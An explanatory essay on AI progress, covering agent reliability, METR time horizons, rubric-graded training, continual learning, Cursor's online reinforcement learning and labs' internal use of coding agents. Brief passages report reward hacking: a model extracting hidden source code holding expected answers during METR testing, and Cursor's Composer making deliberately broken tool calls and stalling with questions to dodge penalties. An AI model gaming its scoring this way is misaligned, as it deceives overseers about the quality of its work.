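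A laboratory that buys an environment isn't deploying its model, because nobody relies on the model's work. A simulated shop has no customers, and the laboratory can reset it after every mistake. The people who supply the knowledge don't have to use AI. A retired accountant could help to build a realistic set of accounts for a model to practise on, even if no accounting firm would let the model work on its books. For tasks like this, slow adoption doesn't stop the laboratory from learning.

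The pace then depends on how quickly experts can explain their work and how much the laboratory will pay them. Deployment can still help the laboratory decide what to buy, because customers' complaints show which failures matter. Without them, an engineer who has never worked in a warehouse might spend a week on a problem that warehouse staff solved years ago.

Someone also has to define success correctly. Two of the Lean community's four checks on the Riemann proof concerned whether the code stated and proved the right theorem. Mathematicians had agreed on what that theorem should say long before anyone could prove it. But a company that builds an environment for handling insurance claims has to write its own definition of a well-handled claim. If the definition leaves out treating a grieving customer decently, a model can score full marks without doing so.

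## Whether skill on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended work

Training a model on millions of marked mathematics problems may improve only its mathematics, or it may also make it better at planning a research project. Transfer occurs when training on some tasks improves a model's performance on tasks it never trained on. In 2025, Narayanan accepted transfer from games to open-ended tasks, which have no automatic check of success, as the test of the speed-limit thesis.

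This carryover is hard to measure, though. In her conversation with Narayanan, Cotra pointed out that a tester can't tell whether a model has gone beyond its training without knowing what the training contained, and outsiders don't know that. Narayanan thought the thesis was testable but too broad for a yes-or-no forecasting question. People would have to collect many indicators and judge which worldview they fit better.

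### Two agents with the same score

An AI system can seem to lack skill when it actually lacks reliability, which is how consistently and safely it succeeds. Suppose two agents both score 70% on a test, but one completes the same 70 out of 100 tasks every time, while the other has a 70% chance of completing any task on each attempt. In the AI as Normal Technology keynote, Narayanan said that a company could safely give the first agent the tasks it can do, while the second is "pretty useless" for deployment. None of the agent benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined distinguished between the two.

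Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the difference by running each task several times and calculating the outcome consistency:

*C* = average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

Here *p* is the agent's success rate on one task. For the steady agent, *p* is always 1 or 0, so *C* is 1. For the erratic agent, *C* is (2 × 0.7 − 1)², or 0.16. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0.

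The erratic agent is still useful if a program can check its answers. In five attempts at a task, it succeeds at least once 99.8% of the time, and the program can pick out the attempt that worked. Without a check, the user has to trust a single attempt, and the agent gets all five right only 17% of the time. Reliability therefore matters most in open-ended work, where answers are harder to check.

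Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest of which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service. The researchers ran each task five times, then reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. They grouped twelve measures into four dimensions:

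| Dimension | What it covers | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts turn out the same way | Low for all models, and smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with changed wording, tools or formats | Most coped well with broken tools, but rewording still caused many failures |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success | Average confidence became more accurate, but on GAIA models got no better at telling their successes from their failures |
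| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results | The newest models broke far fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

The overall score averages the first three dimensions. The small overall rise that Narayanan reported in the keynote combines moderate gains in customer service with almost none on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the structure of the airline tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, though they can't rule out other causes.

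This study doesn't directly test transfer to open-ended work, because a program can grade both benchmarks. It does show that accuracy can rise a lot without making agents much more dependable. But agents must become consistent as their accuracy approaches 100%, because an agent with an average success rate of *a* must have an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Even so, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time could do serious damage when it fails, such as deleting a customer's database.

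Accuracy of confidence and safety improved noticeably, but consistency improved little. Rabanser and colleagues think developers probably trained deliberately for the first two. If they are right, part of the reliability problem remains because developers have put less effort into it, not because a laboratory can't work on it.

### Longer tasks and messier ones

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress on long tasks. METR pays professionals to complete a set of tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve showing how an AI agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Task length measures difficulty by how long people take, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes. In 2025,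 OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

A steady agent and an erratic one can have the same 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. By the formula above, its outcome consistency was at least 0.67, so on this kind of software work it was much closer to the steady agent.

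Models then became too capable for the test to measure well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a member of METR's staff predicted a horizon of over 100 hours on similar software tasks by the end of 2026. Agents had already completed some well-specified software projects that would take people weeks or months, though not perfectly.

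METR's time horizon trend is more robust than its estimate for any single model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a plausible systematic error in those times could make a model's estimated horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Equal percentage increases in the horizon also don't represent equal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

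Another problem with automatic marking is that skill at satisfying a marking program doesn't always carry over to doing the job, and can get in the way of it. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

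METR also chose unusually tidy tasks, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. It reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and scored substantially lower when evaluators judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it by algorithm. In other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

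A big difference in horizons can still mean a fairly short delay. Suppose the horizon in some field is 100 times shorter than in software but doubles just as quickly. It would take between six and seven doublings to reach software's current level, or just under four years at one doubling every seven months. Forecasters of fast progress could reasonably accept that delay. But the calculation assumes that messy work follows the same trend, which is disputed.

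Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) and warned that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks are much longer, and some depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful.

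On the same design work, however, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", when models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The bar was presumably lower than real usefulness, but the models still improved visibly within a year on work that no program can grade. METR's Matt Putz nevertheless expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

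### Agents at work on real projects

In an open-world evaluation, people give an agent a long, messy task outside a controlled benchmark and then study what it did. The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) describes several, including a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

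Agents have had some clear successes. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in the App Store. It needed human help once, when it couldn't find login details it had stored. The project took many different steps and involved dealing with a real company, but it had a clear end point, and a simple app doesn't require much originality.

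Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a harder task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the main question from each of two AI papers, gave it to an agent, and asked the original authors to review the paper that the agent wrote. The original papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to models that make predictions from tables. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional computing power for experiments.

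The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own initial ideas, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and then argued that no method of that kind could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000 budget.

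The agents handled the engineering much better than most of the team had expected. Nine of 11 colleagues had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Instead the agents repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This is good evidence that skill on checkable tasks carries over to messy technical work, or at least that the agents' skills are broad enough to cover it.

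Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead the study, are well known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and the team says this could have influenced its choices. But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made many of the same mistakes when it worked on the question about tables. It again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. Unlike the first agent, it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, and it found a realistic dataset, which the first agent had mostly done without.

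Both models are now out of date. Hong (2026) ran a newer test, though the account of it in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* is less detailed. Hong gave six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. So the gap had not closed by November, although the result doesn't show how far below the standard the models were.

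Some of the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found have little to do with open-endedness. For example, both agents exceeded a nine-page limit, which a program can check, so a laboratory could penalise this in training without asking any customers. Teaching an agent when to give up on an idea is harder, because the right moment depends on what would have happened if it had kept going.

### Rewards for work that no program can mark

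Laboratories can extend reinforcement learning to open-ended work by using another model to mark the answers. An expert writes a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and the marking model scores the answer on each point. A rubric for a legal brief might give 40% of the marks for citing the right precedents, 40% for answering the opponent's best argument and 20% for clarity. A brief that achieves everything except clarity gets a reward of 0.8. Training can then proceed as it does in mathematics, although the reward now depends on the marking model's judgement.

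Kirgis and colleagues found a reason to think this could work for research. Their agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. For example, both the human and the AI reviewer of the personas paper complained that the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. The agents used this criticism poorly, adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the study. If AI can recognise bad research before it can produce good research, a laboratory could train models on its judgements.

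However, the verdicts would need to be more informative than they were here. The agents' own reviewer did not accept any draft in fifteen rounds of revision. Since both papers were bad, a program that printed "reject" every time would have been just as accurate. But it would be useless for training, because only differences between scores matter there. For the same reason, a reviewer that is too generous by the same amount every time does no harm, as long as it ranks better work above worse.

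Training can also work despite random mistakes in ranking. Suppose a marker picks the better of two answers only 60% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the majority of 101 such judgements will be right about 98% of the time. Shared biases don't average out. If every copy of the marker favours confident prose, the model will learn to write confident prose, and will learn it faster with more computing power. DeepSeek limited its use of a scoring model for a similar reason.

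Progress on open-ended work therefore depends on how well the marker judges quality. METR's result on philosophical arguments is a bad sign, because judging arguments is close to what a marker of open-ended work has to do. But people can correct the marker. A laboratory could have paid the experts who rejected the agents' papers to score a hundred drafts, and slow adoption of AI wouldn't have prevented this.

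### What the remaining gap is evidence for

The most impressive results on unfamiliar tasks come from newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players must work out for themselves. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer software, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half as long. These results show a lot of transfer if OpenAI trained the model on nothing similar, but the scores can't establish whether it did. Doing well at new games after practising on other games would also fall short of what Narayanan asked for.

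AI models' skill is uneven even across subjects that a program can grade. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. These small differences suggest that the leading models share a broad base of ability, and that each developer's choices then improve it more in some subjects than in others.

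Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on checkable and open-ended work. The gap is real, and it may be growing, since models have advanced so quickly in mathematics and programming. But models can get better at open-ended work even as the gap widens, as METR's ratings of evaluation design suggest. The speed of that improvement matters more to how fast capability grows than the size of the gap.

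Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the gap could hold back AI research as a whole, because the steps that remain slow would soon take up most of the time. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they apply Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much a process speeds up when only some of its steps get faster. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work 100 times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/100). Research goes about twice as fast if *f* is half, and nearly five times as fast if *f* is 80%.

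The formula assumes that researchers can't replace the slow steps with fast ones, but sometimes they can. A laboratory with mediocre judgement might try 1,000 ideas and keep whatever works, provided that each test needs few resources and a small test predicts the result of a large one. Kirgis and colleagues accept that progress may not depend on the open-ended skills they measured. AI as Normal Technology also leaves open how quickly better training could remove the weaknesses.

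As of December 2026, agents have partly met the test from 2025. They can now do long technical projects with many unplanned obstacles, which takes much broader skill than solving set problems. They have not shown equally strong research judgement, and outsiders can't tell how much of their progress came from transfer rather than practice on similar work. Narayanan could fairly say that the evidence falls short of significant transfer to open-ended tasks, but it would be harder for him to show that a lack of deployment caused the shortfall.

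AI research is the clearest case, because the people with the best judgement about it already work at the laboratories and can grade an agent's proposals without any outside customers. Other professions are less convenient, but a company can hire nurses or lawyers to write rubrics and criticise drafts. This could fail if the hired experts like work that disappoints the people it is for. The simulated airline customers, for example, rated agents more highly than real people did. A laboratory would then need contact with real users, though perhaps only a few hundred of them.

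## Learning on the job

A few hundred real users can show a laboratory where its model fails, but the model's weights are fixed, so it will make the same mistakes with later users until the laboratory retrains it. *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, by Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, defines continual learning as the ability to "acquire, retain, and refine knowledge over time". An AI system with this ability would make lasting improvements from experience after its initial training, as an employee improves on the job. Using the system would also train it, so the pace of adoption could matter much more for capability than it does now.

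### Substitutes for learning

Current products have several ways to carry a lesson forward:

| Method | Where the lesson sits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long context window | In the text the model is reading at the moment | It disappears when the session ends |
| Stored notes | In files or a database that the model can look up | Only what someone wrote down survives |
| Periodic retraining | In the weights of the next version | The laboratory has to collect the data and train again |
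| Continual learning | In the weights or another lasting memory, soon after the experience | No method yet works reliably at full scale |

A context window is the text a model can take into account at once. The largest hold about two million tokens (words or parts of words), which is roughly 25 novels according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In a June 2026 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked whether a model could simply keep its first six months at a company in its context window. A person who listened to speech at 150 words a minute for eight hours every working day would hear about nine million words in six months, or about 12 million tokens. That is only six times what the largest windows hold, so the idea isn't far-fetched. But the estimate leaves out everything the person sees, and the model would also have to find the relevant remark among millions of words.

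Learning in the weights avoids this search but causes another problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what the model learned before. Suppose a tiny model estimates delivery times by adding the number of parcels times one weight to the number of flights of stairs times another. It trains on deliveries of one parcel up one flight, which take ten minutes, and settles on weights of 5 and 5. Then it trains only on ground-floor deliveries of one parcel, which take one minute. Its estimate of five minutes is too high, so training lowers the parcel weight to 1. The stairs weight stays at 5 because these examples contain no stairs. The model is now right about the ground floor, but it predicts six minutes for a delivery up one flight instead of the correct ten.

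Weights of 1 and 9 fit all the deliveries, old and new, and the model would have reached them if it had kept training on the old examples alongside the new ones. A language model uses the same billions of weights for all its skills, so training it on one firm's accounts can make its French worse. Developers usually mix old data with new to prevent this. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones. This technique, called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), works for small changes but not for a large new skill.

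In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a model new facts in the ordinary way, and its score on a standard set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. With LoRA it fell by 71%. They then used a model with a large bank of memory entries and changed only the few entries that the new facts used most. This model learned the new facts just as well, and its score fell by only 11%.

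### Why models that can't learn are hard to employ

In a June 2025 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that the lack of continual learning is a main reason why big companies get so little ordinary labour out of AI. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help with essays, and rated the models five out of ten at these jobs. The models improved during a session after Patel rewrote a few of their paragraphs, but lost the improvement when the session ended. Patel's human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked.

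Patel doubts that written notes can fill the gap. If a saxophone teacher gave each student only one attempt, then handed written advice to the next student, no amount of advice would let a beginner play well at the first try. Similarly, after Claude Code summarised a long session to save space, it often undid an improvement it had worked out with Patel, because the summary left out the reason for it.

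The saxophone is a slightly unfair comparison, since much of what an office worker learns is easier to put into words than how to blow into a reed. Patel's December 2025 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast has a better example. At a dinner, a biologist described having to decide whether dots on microscope slides were macrophages, a kind of immune cell, and an AI researcher said that developers could easily train a model for that. Patel argues that they would need one training process for the way this laboratory prepares its slides, another for the next small task, and so on through a hundred judgements a day. People are valuable because they pick these things up from a few words of correction.

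The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied under the June essay that some fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, but nobody had yet packaged this as an easy feature. Greenblatt also thought the more basic obstacle for most useful tasks was that models couldn't yet match what a human programmer does in three hours. That was a good objection in 2025, but it is much weaker now that agents often complete a day's programming or more, so the inability to learn on the job is more likely to be what holds them back.

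Greenblatt thinks people and models differ in degree. Models are worse at judging whether their own work went well, and they learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. Greenblatt puts the computing in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, which is about 3,000 lifetimes. A model that learned as efficiently as the best people, with computing on the scale of those training runs, would become vastly superhuman almost at once. Since that hasn't happened, such learning must be either hard to find or require a lot of computing to run. Greenblatt expects laboratories to automate AI research fully before they find it.

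Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. A forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027* replied with even odds by the end of 2028. They agreed about most of the obstacles, but the forecaster expected automated coding to speed up research so much that inventions that seemed likely to come in 2032 would arrive years sooner. The forecaster also noted that the models in *AI 2027* gain this ability gradually, through extra training every week and then every day on data that increasingly comes from real work. So the scenario includes a form of deployment feedback, although a laboratory could collect some of it from its own staff.

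### When use becomes training

Patel's argument implies that slow adoption directly limits capability. If a model can learn law only by working for lawyers, then a model that no law firm will employ stays poor at law. But wide adoption could make capabilities grow quickly, because copies of a model, unlike people, can combine what they learn. If a thousand copies worked at a thousand firms, each could start the next day with what all of them had learned. Patel thinks such a system might become superintelligent without any further improvement in its algorithms, and calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

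Capability in a profession might grow slowly while the first few firms try an AI system, then quickly as improvements attract more firms. Slow adoption would still limit growth in the early stage, but a forecast that extended the early pace for decades would be far too low.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also thinks of deployment as part of learning. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". He hoped to build a system like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who doesn't yet know much. The laboratory would release it as a good learner who was not yet an expert, and it would then learn to be a programmer or a doctor through trial and error.

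David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in their April 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitating human data is approaching its limits. They say agents should learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards that come from the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. But this experience doesn't require customers. One of their examples, AlphaProof, learned mathematics by producing proofs for a program to check. Their argument therefore supports continual learning more clearly than it supports a need for wide adoption.

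A laboratory might also invent the learning method in private and release it only when it works. Reed doubts this, because researchers can't tell which of two learning methods is better without a varied set of real problems to try them on. That seems too strong, since a laboratory could hold back part of its own work, or a few hundred purchased environments, as a test and see which method learns them faster. It couldn't be sure that the better method would also do best in a hospital, but it would have a reasonable first version. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* makes a related argument that if a shortage of data makes every step take 50% longer, steps of 12, six and three months become 18, nine and four and a half, so progress takes longer but still accelerates.

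### Cursor's two-hour loop

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published the clearest account of a model that learns from its users. The company's Tab model suggests the next change whenever a programmer types or moves the cursor, and by September 2025 it was handling over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how the company trained the model on which suggestions programmers accepted.

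Bad suggestions are distracting, so the model should make one only when the programmer is reasonably likely to accept it. Suppose the threshold is 25%. The model then gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The average reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted and -0.15 for one with a 10% chance, so the model maximizes its reward by not showing suggestions with less than a 25% chance. Cursor's real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on later suggestions elsewhere in the code.

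The training algorithm needs programmers' reactions to the current version of the model, because reactions to an older version no longer reflect what the model would do. After each update, Cursor therefore releases the new version and collects fresh data, which takes 1.5 to two hours. At 400 million requests a day, Cursor receives about 33 million in two hours. It can release updates this often because a bad suggestion does little harm when the programmer can just keep typing.

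The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If programmers had accepted 25 out of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 out of 79 and reject 54 instead of 75. Most of the benefit seems to have come from fewer interruptions. Application capability clearly improved, but the figures provide little evidence about model capability, because they don't show that the model learned to write code it couldn't write before.

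Cursor then applied the idea to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs programs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. Each round uses billions of tokens from real sessions, and Cursor tests the new version for lost abilities before releasing it. A comparison of versions among users showed useful but small gains. Edits by Composer 1.5 were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%.

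The agent also learned to exploit the scoring. Cursor discarded examples in which the agent called a tool incorrectly, so the agent began to avoid penalties by making broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. Later it put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed and corrected both problems. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to catch than a simulation does, because people who want their work done will complain.

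That depends on what the company measures. GitHub, which makes a rival tool, found that maximising the acceptance rate could favour lots of short, simple suggestions. The company also began to measure how much of the suggested code programmers kept, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*. Cursor's feedback loop also adds to skills that the model gains mostly from other training. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor built the next version on an openly available model, Kimi K2.5. Cursor gave it further pre-training on code, then used large-scale reinforcement learning in a close imitation of its product.

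Longer tasks will slow the loop. Tab is updated every two hours, so it can go through more than 4,000 rounds in a year. An agent whose tasks take a week can go through at most 52 if each round has to wait for finished work from the latest version. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because the user judges a complete result. But each judgement would have to teach the model much more. Ashvin Nair, who leads model development at Cursor, said in Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025) that models are a few orders of magnitude less data-efficient than people. A model may repeat a bug within the same conversation, whereas a programmer learns not to introduce it again.

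Nair thinks Cursor could do this because it is small and its product staff sit next to its machine-learning staff. Nair thinks OpenAI would find it harder because its product is more complicated and the two groups work far apart. If so, a company with hundreds of millions of users can still learn slowly from them.

### Methods that learn from a single attempt

Cursor gets millions of reactions to short suggestions, but most jobs produce few results and each one takes a while. The usual form of reinforcement learning also compares several attempts at the same task, but a lab can't ask a customer to have the same conversation 16 times.

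On-policy self-distillation needs only one attempt. Malde (2026), in *Scaling up Continual Learning*, describes the process, which works roughly like this:

1. The model attempts a real task.
2. The developer gives a second copy of the same model a hint, such as advice on how to solve the problem.
3. The copy with the hint goes through the first copy's attempt and calculates, at each word, which words it would have considered likely.
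4. Training moves the model without the hint towards those probabilities.

The model therefore gets guidance on every word instead of one score at the end. This helps it learn, just as a student learns more from comments throughout an essay than from a grade alone.

Malde found that the method became unstable in a model with 120 billion parameters on tasks with 50 to 100 tool calls. Over a long task, the model's attempt drifts far from what the copy with the hint would have done. The copy's repeated corrections then teach the model to fill its reasoning with "wait" and "but". A hint can also reveal too much. If the hint is that a customer can't log in because a security token has expired, the model may learn to assume the answer. Malde's company, Trajectory, has another model rewrite such a hint as advice to check the logs.

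With these and other fixes, Malde says, a 120-billion-parameter model did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on APEX-Agents, a set of long tasks that often need over 100 tool calls. Malde gave no scores, and Trajectory sells this kind of training, so the result is promising but hard to assess. Malde also calls the present state "pseudo-continual" because data arrives continuously, but the company still trains in batches and uploads the model again after each one.

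Other researchers want to change the design of the model. Google's Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when something unexpected happens, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, uses layers that change at different speeds, so that fast layers can absorb new information while slow ones preserve the old. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard designs on several benchmarks, but the largest version had only 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". Google also didn't test whether HOPE could learn new skills in real settings.

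Narayanan has a similar complaint about the whole field. In the AI as Normal Technology keynote, he said he had expected continual learning researchers to study how a system could improve its representations, the concepts it uses to think about a problem. But he found that they mostly try to prevent forgetting, and care more about facts and skills than representations. He presented this as an impression from reading the literature, and the tests of HOPE and sparse memory fit it fairly well.

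How much this matters depends on the job. A new bookkeeper mainly has to learn a firm's facts and habits, and a model that retained those would already be far more employable. A scientist sometimes needs a concept that nobody has had before. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly distinguishes learning only from the context window, which probably recombines concepts the model already has, from learning in the weights, which could form new ones. Narayanan's objection is therefore a better reason to doubt that continual learning will soon produce great scientists than that it will produce good bookkeepers.

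Some people at Anthropic were much more optimistic. Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seemed, and the researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. Patel argued in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that recent progress had come mainly from huge amounts of task-specific data, not from learning more from each example. In August 2026 he was still writing about continual learning as something to come.

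### Combining what the copies learn

Even with a good learning method, the second of Patel's consequences depends on pooling what different copies of the model learn. In one version of this idea, which Patel takes from the researcher Beren Millidge, specialised agents do jobs and a central model periodically trains on what they have learned. Updating a separate copy of the model for each customer is easier than merging thousands of copies that have changed in different ways, and Patel expects merging to take longer to solve.

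Each additional copy will also learn less that is new. Patel, in a passage quoted by a reader on Dwarkesh Podcast, supposes that the first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal and the next 1,000 less, and suggests that the total might follow a power law. If the amount learned grows as *N*^*b*, where *N* is the number of copies, then 1,000 copies learn a fraction (1,000/1,000,000)^*b* of what a million would. That fraction is 50% if *b* = 0.1, so a few firms that adopt early could teach a model half of what the whole industry could. It falls to 3% if *b* = 0.5, and slow adoption would then greatly reduce what the model learns. Patel doesn't estimate *b*. The reader who quoted him thinks that many jobs, including AI research, have so many rare situations that even the billionth copy would learn something important.

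Many customers won't let a laboratory pool what its models learn from their work. A law firm has a duty to protect its clients' secrets, and a model trained on its files might reveal those secrets to a rival firm's lawyers. A bank may let its own copy of a model learn on the job but forbid the laboratory to merge that copy with other customers' copies. These contracts limit what the shared model can learn, so adoption can be high while deployment feedback stays low.

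In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel expects laboratories to bargain for this data. They might charge less to customers who let them train on difficult, valuable work, and withhold their best models from those who refuse. Patel also thinks they would release models sooner, because they would get no customer feedback while a model was used only internally. Customers who agreed to the training would find it harder to leave, since a new provider's model would have to learn their business from scratch. A company that understands it could get locked in this way may withhold its data to keep its bargaining position, even if it isn't worried about privacy.

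Personal copies are also expensive to run. A laboratory uses its chips efficiently when one set of weights serves thousands of requests at once. Patel estimates that the most efficient number is over 2,400 for a model like DeepSeek's V3, and thinks that a single user with fully personalised weights might need over 100 times as much computing per request. Large organisations could generate enough requests to run their own copies efficiently, but they are often slow to adopt new AI products. The small firms that adopt fastest might have to share a model or use small add-ons such as LoRA instead of fully personalised weights.

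A model that changes every day is also harder to trust, for the same reason that Waymo's frequently updated software is. Patel warns that users might deliberately teach a shared model harmful behaviour. Cursor can test a new version within hours because a bad one does little damage. A hospital would have good reason to insist on fixed weights, so the workplaces where AI could learn the most from practice may be the last to allow it to learn on the job.

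Reed suggests that laboratories could avoid much of this by going into business themselves, one industry at a time, so that they own the data from the start. For AI research, their own workplaces already produce exactly the data they need, and they can train on it without asking a customer.

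## AI companies as their own first users

When an engineer at Anthropic asks Claude why training jobs keep crashing, the company is deploying its own model. A wrong answer wastes time and money on real work, and anyone who notices the mistake can tell the people who train the next version. This internal deployment complicates the distinction between capability and diffusion, because the laboratory gets feedback from real use, but no outside customer has to adopt the model and usually no regulator has to approve it first.

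Alexander argues in the AI Futures Project reply that concerns about slow diffusion "lose most of their force" inside AI laboratories. Cotra feared that, as a result, companies would use their best models mainly for research and everyone else would feel the effects late and suddenly.

### How fast the companies adopted their own tools

Before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic. OpenAI's researchers took up coding agents even faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents in January but used more than $600 worth a day, at list prices, by mid-August. Agents were then working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. By October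 the median had reached $2,400 a day, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), though part of that rise may come from a switch to more expensive models.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares how OpenAI's staff and its customers use Codex, the company's coding agent. Nearly everyone at OpenAI used it, while adoption elsewhere was lower and more uneven. But the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who weren't software developers. OpenAI clearly isn't saving its agents for research, so Cotra's fear hasn't come true so far.

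Alexander is right that laboratories adopt AI much faster than hospitals do, but even laboratories took time. Codex came out in April 2025, and agents didn't work more hours than people in OpenAI's research organisation until June 2026. Nobody was stopping the staff from using Codex sooner. The early versions may not have been good enough, or people may have needed time to learn how to use them. The delay was about a year, whereas factories took 40 years to adopt electricity.

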